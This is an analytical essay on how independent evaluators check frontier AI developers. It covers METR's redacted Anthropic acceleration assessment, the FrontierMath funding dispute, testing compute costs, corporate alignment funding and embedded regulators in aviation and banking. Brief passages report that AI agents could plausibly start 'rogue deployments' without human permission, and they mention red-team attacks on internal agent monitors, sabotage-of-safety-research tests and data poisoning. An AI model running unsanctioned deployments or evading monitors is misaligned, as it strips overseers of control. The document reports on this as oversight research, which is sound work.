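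METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic had shown METR measurements from the main stages of training, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful facts in the assessment because they place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

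Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although the company could decline individual requests. METR could compare Anthropic's records with what employees said, but it could not rerun a benchmark to check the company's scoring, because it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

Anthropic combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, using its own version of an index that Epoch AI designed. In its main analysis, METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

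The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper. The ratio fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

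METR also used other evidence to reach its final judgement. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. It is much less informative about open-ended work, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

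Working out how much of the speed-up came from AI was harder. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight, and a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for it to run. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

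METR's inside access changed what it could conclude. The scores of the unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. A government institute that tests only models that are about to launch could have missed the trend.

### What Anthropic removed

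METR's agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This motive is reasonable. If a training method had doubled the company's speed, describing it publicly would help competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI would not want that either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

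The missing analysis of bottlenecks may be the biggest loss for policymakers. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Officials can read METR's estimate of the current speed and dispute its method, but they have much less evidence for judging whether that speed will last.

METR tried to limit the damage with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some entries are vague because a clear description would have revealed the secret. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

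### How to judge a conclusion with hidden evidence

The published index alone supports some acceleration, but its range of 1.1 to 2.9 is compatible with a small one. A reader who gives no weight to METR's private evidence should still think that progress has probably sped up, but be quite unsure by how much. Readers need METR's word mainly to narrow the range and to attribute the change to AI.

Evaluators also deserve more trust when they report a result that contradicts their own forecast than when they report one that confirms it. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now on its technical staff, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company could still mislead evaluators, however, by showing them unrepresentative data.

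Anthropic's bias is harder to correct for, because the company could have had reasons to want METR's number higher or lower. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress that would alarm a regulator.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had described the underlying problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Investors can accept a short opinion from a financial auditor because auditors share detailed rules for reaching one. METR has no comparable rules, so its readers needed to see more of the reasoning than they did in this case.

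### The August report and Anthropic's own threshold

METR's access was most clearly useful when it compared two versions of one document. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

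METR calculated from the private figures that research was moving 1.97 times as fast by one of the company's leading indicators. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate, but it didn't show how close the company's estimate was to two. An evaluator who had seen only the public version could not have raised the objection.

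METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought the company had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold in its safety policy.

On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic stated in an amended share-offering document that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it had not conceded METR's point about July.

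The timing does not prove that METR caused the announcement. Anthropic had the same data before METR did, and a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to disclose what it expects. Internal drafts might show whether METR's criticism changed the decision, but none are public.

METR had also criticised the previous risk report, in which Anthropic argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) said the evidence did not adequately support this claim. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

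Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR prepared an updated review to reflect them. METR published both reviews and advised readers to use the original, which judged the report as METR had first received it. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have published only the updated one. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, but it did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out.

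### METR's money and its contracts

METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. METR says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free tokens (the units in which developers charge for using a model) for evaluations, research and engineering. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the 2026 assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

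METR's finances have become much stronger. Its *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven years of CAISSI's budget. If a developer stopped giving METR tokens, it could now pay for much of its use of public models itself. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model or a company's training records, so developers have more power over METR through access than through money.

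The terms on publication have varied a great deal, even within one year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four developers, February to March | Redact its own non-public information or leave without notice to the public, but not veto the report | Companies removed some supporting details |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misaligned AI, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
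| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information, with METR free to tell readers | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

The contract with the harshest terms produced no redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the company's internal risk report and changed no conclusion during Anthropic's review of their text. They had less secret material to disclose than the team that studied Anthropic's research. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare contracts, since a developer can also avoid them by showing the evaluator very little. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the conclusions were also unaffected by review, according to METR staff member Sato, although a few details and some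 longer extracts of the model's reasoning were removed.

METR has been unusually frank about how these relationships affect its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR admitted that its need for good relations with companies had influenced the pilot's design and some of its own decisions. It objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main conclusions.

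Each of these choices is defensible, and METR stands by its findings. But under Kwak's account of cultural capture, we would expect the same set of choices from honest people who need companies to invite them back. Because companies had the right to leave silently, readers also cannot know whether a fifth company, beyond the four that finished the pilot, began it and withdrew when the results looked bad.

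### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

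Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected the idea when Anthropic's chief executive proposed it in September. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and that the two organisations are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges notes that financial auditors would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

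The objection about authority is hard to answer because METR cannot make Anthropic renew its access or act on its findings. The objection about closeness is weaker because METR's reviewers have publicly said that one Anthropic report lacked adequate evidence and that another was less informative than it should have been. But those were disagreements about reasoning, and METR accepted in both cases that the risk was low. It has not yet had to announce that a company it works with every day is running an unacceptable risk.

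### FrontierMath: a test its subject owned

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written hundreds of original problems for it, with answers that a computer could check. Leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The problems were unpublished because if a developer trains a model on a test's questions and answers, a high score may show only that the model remembers them.

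On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a startling result at the time. On the same day Epoch AI revised its paper on FrontierMath to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

The connection drew wide attention in January 2025, when a user of the forum LessWrong wrote that many people, including some who had been paid to work on the problems, had not known about it. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were not sure they would have taken part had they known.

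Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the group had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI then disclosed more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see the problems and solutions, apart from a set Epoch AI would hold back.

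OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score was legitimate, though Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Even if OpenAI kept it, some doubt remains, because a developer can use a test without training on it, for instance by choosing the model version that scores best.

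### The held-out problems as a check

Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, which would receive only the questions. If a model had learned the other solutions in training, it should do noticeably better on those problems than on equally hard ones among the 50.

The set was still being built when OpenAI announced o3's score, so it could not settle the argument at the time. It also has only 50 problems. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone will typically move its score by about six percentage points in either direction, which is enough to hide a modest advantage. A developer with the questions could also pay mathematicians to solve them, although that would be deliberate cheating rather than careless use of old files.

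In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This was far below the score from OpenAI's December run, but there were innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI had used more computing power, the released model was a different version, and Epoch AI had used a newer set of problems.

In January 2026 Epoch AI got a more reassuring result when it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the benchmark's hardest tier. The model solved five of the 28 problems that OpenAI had full access to and ten of the 20 that it didn't. If the model had relied on memorised answers, it should have done better on the first group. There were too few problems to show much else, and the test used a different model from the one that started the dispute.

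### Which arrangement told readers more?

METR was much more open about its relationship with the developer than Epoch AI was. Its assessment begins by stating Anthropic's right to redact and how the company used it, so sceptical readers know from the first paragraph where to be careful. People who read about FrontierMath in November 2024 had no such warning. The mathematicians were worse off, because they had to decide whether to contribute without knowing a fact that might have changed their decision.

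FrontierMath was easier to check, though. Once o3 was public, Epoch AI could run it, publish a lower score and explain the difference. It could also use the held-out problems to test for the specific abuse that people feared. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence on bottlenecks in a similar way, however honestly METR describes the gap. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about the October arrangement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

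An evaluator can easily prevent the failures seen with FrontierMath by refusing any contract that hides who is paying and by putting promises about training data in writing. METR's problem is harder to solve, because if it had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic might have shown it much less, and METR would not have discovered how far the private August report differed from the public one.

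### Do evaluators have a shared standard?

An evaluator that demands better terms risks losing the work to one that asks for less. A shared minimum standard reduces this risk if the main evaluators all keep to it. In December 2025, METR, the research lab Transluce and several other organisations launched the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations.

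The standard is voluntary and cannot force a developer to grant access. Its usefulness depends on whether members turn down work that falls short of it and whether governments refuse to give credit for such work. How they treat developers' vetoes over publication would be a good test. Under the terms of METR's October review, Anthropic could have blocked publication, and readers might never have known that the review existed. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

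Developers are writing their own criteria for outside evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. These conditions are sensible, but a company that writes the criteria and chooses who meets them could change the criteria or the evaluator after an unwelcome report. The EU's AI Office could adopt a minimum standard for judging whether developers have met the Code of Practice's clause on outside evaluators, which would give evaluators a firmer basis for negotiating with developers.

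### What governments gain and lose

Nonprofit evaluators mainly help by providing information that governments would struggle to obtain themselves. METR published an estimate of Anthropic's research speed while the European Commission was still sending written questions to developers and CAISI had stopped publishing. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and found new weaknesses in both companies' systems. Companies may be more willing to allow such tests because METR is not a regulator.

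Relying on METR also has practical risks. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes an unnamed METR speaker who described independent evaluators as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to keep up with requests from both companies and governments. The recent donations will help, but few people have the necessary skills, and an expert who spends the autumn at Anthropic is unavailable to advise the AI Office during that time.

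A small organisation that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

A government that depends on METR is also limited by METR's contracts. If Anthropic ended METR's access, officials would lose their source too, with no right to object. A minister who reads the November assessment sees the same redacted text as everyone else, even if her own institute helps to fund METR.

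Governments with legal powers can get around this last problem. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, and the European Commission could try a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act. METR's table of redactions would make a subpoena or request easier to draft because it lists what exists. Britain has no such power over Anthropic, but AISI, as one of METR's funders, could ask METR to negotiate contracts that let AISI read the full evidence in confidence. Developers might then show METR less, since for some of them a foreign government could read whatever they shared.

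## Who supplies the compute for safety tests

A tester with full permission to examine a model still needs compute to run it. A thorough test can use billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR gets many of its tokens free from the companies it studies. A government can buy its own tokens or build a supercomputer, but the supercomputer can't run a model unless the developer shares the weights.

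### Why one test takes so many tokens

To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, testers build a simulated one and let the model attack it by running commands and reading the results. One of AISI's simulations, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

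Models also perform differently from one attempt to the next, so AISI gives each model ten runs at this simulation.

Testers must also let a model work long enough for the test to measure what it can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a technical paper from AISI, describes tests that allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit on public benchmarks. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, software replaced the older parts with a summary so that the agent could continue.

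In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain took about twice as many tokens as the one before.

AISI later expressed the effect in human working time. It estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they would succeed as often at tasks that take about 14 hours. An official who saw only the lower estimate could badly underestimate the danger. Extra tokens don't help with everything, though. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

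### What a round of testing costs

Suppose a test of one risk, such as hacking, has 200 tasks, each run 10 times. If a run uses 5 million tokens and a million tokens cost $10, each run costs $50 and the test costs $100,000. Testing 20 models for five risks would cost $10 million, which is CAISSI's annual budget.

AISI's published costs are a better guide than these round numbers. Its hacking runs, capped at 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also gives, for several models, the price of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network. The table applies these prices to the same 200 tasks and 10 runs.

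| Basis | One run | One model, one risk | 20 models, five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | $50 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| AISI hacking tasks, limit of 50 million tokens | $10 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Simulated network, Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $170,000 | $17 million |
| Simulated network, GLM-5.2 | $46 | $92,000 | $9.2 million |
| Simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $2,380 | $238,000 |

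The real price is far below $10 per million tokens, probably because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step and developers charge less for repeated text. The rows for simulated networks overstate what an institute would spend, since experts have to build each network and AISI has only a few. Ten runs of Opus 4.6 on one network cost about $850.

An institute as rich as AISI can afford $2 million, but the same sum would use up a fifth of CAISSI's budget before it paid any staff. Universities have even less to spend. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times to measure reliability properly would have cost about $320,000.

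Falling prices are of limited help to a government that wants to know what the newest model can do, because it has to pay that model's price. On hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solve, the DeepSeek model costs $0.28 per task and Opus costs $12.50. But Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* gives the list price of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75.

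Crosley also corrects a widely repeated estimate that one 100-million-token attempt with Mythos cost $12,500. The estimate assumes every token was billed at the higher price, so $12,500 is the most the attempt could have cost. Still, newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so testers need to buy more tokens as well as pay higher prices. In one test by Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing piece of software.

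### Free tokens from the company under test

The simplest way to pay for a test is to let the developer supply the tokens. The developer pays only to run its own chips, while the tester would have to pay the list price. AISI's articles give the cost of its runs but not who paid for them.

A donor that limits the tokens can also make a model appear less capable without editing the report. If a developer offered only enough compute for 2.5 million tokens per task, an honest tester might conclude that its model could handle two-hour hacking tasks and never discover that it could also handle 14-hour ones. The developer may not intend this and may just be offering its standard research grant. AISI recommends that evaluators publish their limits on tokens, time and spending, which would at least let readers spot the problem.

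If a government pays full price for the compute it uses in testing, the company no longer controls the testing budget, but it still controls what testers can access. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. AISI could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, and buying more tokens would not have changed that.

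Credits from a cloud company make the tester less dependent on the developer, but only for models that the tester can run on rented machines. For a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, the tester still has to send its questions to a service the developer controls. Cloud companies also have their own interests. Amazon and Microsoft both train AI models and have invested in leading developers.

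### What a public supercomputer can run

Britain has the clearest example of public compute for safety work. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,400 Nvidia chips and was the 11th most powerful in the world in November 2025, according to the university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. It is part of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded machines. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the UK government guaranteed AISI its own share of this resource and let AISI decide how to use it. The government also planned to spend over £1 billion to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030.

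But if AISI wants to test OpenAI's newest closed model, Isambard-AI can run only the simulated network and the software that scores the results. The model stays on servers OpenAI controls. AISI could run it in Bristol if OpenAI handed over the weights, but it would have to protect them from theft on a machine that universities and start-ups also use. The European Commission has more reason than AISI to want a secure public machine because it can demand weights by law.

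Public compute is much more useful for testing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, than for testing closed ones. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it did not use their developers' services. A tester who runs an open-weight model on a public machine can keep the tests secret from its developer and return to exactly the same version a year later. Testers have no such guarantee with closed models. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Mythos and Fable from its customers after the American export order. In *UK Sovereign AI* (2026), Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre, presents that episode as the case for national compute.

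The drawback is that open-weight models lag behind the most capable closed ones, by four to seven months in hacking ability according to AISI. A government that tested only open-weight models would therefore learn about some dangers after closed models that pose them were already on the market. AISI also warns that this measurement does not predict whether open models will match the large recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

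Researchers can also use public machines to develop testing methods and to study the inside of a model. They can do both with open-weight models or with small models they train themselves. Hazell mentions a study of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. AISI ran the study on Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, so researchers who use public compute can still work with a developer.

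Government-supplied compute does not always remove the need for company help. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an alignment study from the research group Geodesic Research, acknowledges that the work was possible only because AISI gave the group time on Isambard-AI. The group also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade the results with AI models.

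AISI's share matters to outside groups because the general route to public compute prioritises other fields. The *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, offers each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI. The largest award would be worth about $3.5 million at Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 an hour for a similar chip. The call's priority fields include materials science, fusion and medicine, but not AI safety.

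### Company money in the Alignment Project

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under control. The fund pays outside researchers and doesn't cover AISI's own tests of new models. When it launched in July 2025 with £15 million, its backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The UK government says AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic would also supply compute.

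OpenAI and Microsoft joined AISI's effort to fund alignment research in February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts total funding at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about a fifth. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

The companies' influence over those choices is hard to determine. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would only let AISI fund more projects that had already been vetted. The timing supports this, because OpenAI announced its grant on the day AISI announced the winners. But Anthropic and AWS were already backers when applications opened.

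The rules also give funders more discretion than OpenAI's statement implies. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that a panel assesses applications, but that each funder may score them by its own criteria. AISI's *How to apply* says that funders other than the government may set different grant terms, and asks assessors to consider how a project fits "industry or regulatory needs". A funder could use these provisions to favour work that helps its products, or simply to avoid paying for a project outside its expertise.

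The advisers AISI lists for the project, who guide its research focus, include Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, and a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. None of this shows that an adviser helped choose a winner, but publishing which advisers recused themselves from which decisions would settle the question.

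AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

### Corporate donors to the American research resource

The United States has a broader programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 private partners. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* lists some of the donations to the pilot.

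| Donor | Gift | Condition or form |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million | Includes $24 million of computing on its own platform |
| Microsoft | $20 million | Credits for its Azure cloud, with access to its models as well |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million | Model credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 | Research and teaching at historically Black and minority-serving institutions |
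| Anthropic | Model access for 10 researchers | Work on climate change |

The two largest donors sell chips and cloud computing, and their gifts give researchers experience with their products. OpenAI's safety credits would pay for ten of the $100,000 tests in the worked budget. The credits could support useful academic studies, but not regular testing of every new model.

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 projects, according to NSF. NSF is now paying for a permanent operations centre to coordinate the suppliers and run the portal that researchers use. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it, with $35 million over five years (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). This funding makes the programme's administration less dependent on donors, but it is for running the service, and much of the computing will still have to come from other sources.

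### Has donated compute changed what researchers study?

Some donors restrict what their gifts can be used to study. Researchers could use Anthropic's donation to NAIRR only for work on climate change, and OpenAI's $1 million could not pay for a study of new drugs. Such restrictions aren't necessarily bad for the public, since OpenAI's directs money towards safety.

It would be more worrying if researchers avoided projects that might embarrass a donor, or if donors quietly rejected such projects. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said company money influences university research. The announcements from AISI and OpenAI do not show whether it has had this effect in the Alignment Project, because they name the winners but do not show how each funder scored the proposals.

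The selection of LawZero as one of the winners is some evidence against a simple bias. LawZero is trying to build an AI system whose checking component has as little ability to act on its own as possible, whereas leading developers are selling agents that do more and more by themselves. However, alignment research tends to improve developers' products even when it criticises their methods. A proposal to show that a donor's safeguards fail would be a harder test of bias.

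Some NAIRR researchers use corporate credits and others use government supercomputers. Someone could compare projects of similar quality from the two groups to test whether researchers using donated compute were less likely to examine the donors' products or to publish what they found.

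## Inspectors inside companies: aircraft, banks and nuclear plants

A tester with plenty of compute can still miss whatever a developer keeps on its own servers, including models it never releases. In December 2026 three members of Congress published a draft law, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. American regulators have used similar arrangements for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has stationed examiners in the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Each regulator learned things it could hardly have learned from outside, but each also had a serious failure in which someone close to the problem had seen warning signs.

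### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates some of the checking. It used to appoint individual company engineers, who answered to the FAA for that part of their work. Under a system it introduced in 2005, a manufacturer could choose the employees itself and have them report to its own managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of forty-odd people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

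The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later found it needed MCAS at low speeds too. The new version could move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

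Boeing didn't tell the FAA enough, and the FAA's own offices didn't share what they knew. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 investigation by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, describes a 2013 discussion in which Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. The investigators found no sign that the FAA's representatives at Boeing had passed this on to the agency.

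On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the MAX's flight-control software. The same day, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The group agreed, believing that the software still activated only in rare conditions. But Boeing had told other FAA officials, who were assessing the aircraft's airworthiness, about the software's wider role. The Justice Department described this difference in what FAA officials had been told in its 2021 settlement with Boeing, though a jury later acquitted the pilot of fraud. Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

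The House report cites a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who represented the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a technical decision, but the FAA relied on these employees to warn it.

Replacing company employees with federal staff would not have solved everything. The House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected, including on how well the MAX's rudder cables would survive an engine breaking apart. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the system was effective, though it recommended improvements. U.S. airlines had an excellent safety record while the FAA was delegating more and more.

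### What Congress changed after the crashes

Congress kept delegation but tried to reduce manufacturers' control over the employees who do the delegated work. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work and assign its own advisers for those employees to consult. A supervisor who interferes with the employees' work can face a civil penalty. The act also gave manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection and requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can manoeuvre the aircraft without a pilot's command.

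An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them, since managers could still affect a representative's salary or place in the queue for layoffs. In 2021, after the law had passed, about a third of the 32 employees in an FAA survey of these representatives reported pressure or similar concerns, though the sample was tiny.

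The FAA also took back the more routine task of certifying each finished aircraft as safe to fly after a final check. It stopped letting Boeing do this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with FAA and Boeing staff alternating weeks. The FAA can now regularly compare its own inspections with Boeing's, which it could not do when Boeing did all of them.

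### Examiners at desks in the banks

New York Fed examiners were public employees whose pay didn't depend on the banks, so they didn't have the most obvious conflict of interest seen at Boeing, but they still often deferred to the banks. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis.

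Beim interviewed about two dozen people, most of them at the New York Fed, and found two kinds of deference that reinforced each other. Examiners deferred to the banks, so they looked less hard for problems and followed up less forcefully. They also deferred to their superiors. Findings went through long discussions to reach consensus, and each round could weaken them. One person told Beim he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the consensus and encouraging them to speak.

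Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined in late 2011 as part of this effort and worked on the team at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014. Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander look stronger to European regulators. Segarra's boss thought the deal was legal but shady. The team noticed that Goldman's own terms called for the Fed to raise no objection, and planned to ask the bank about this. Segarra's boss raised the point only gently in the meeting. Afterwards a colleague said they didn't want to discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

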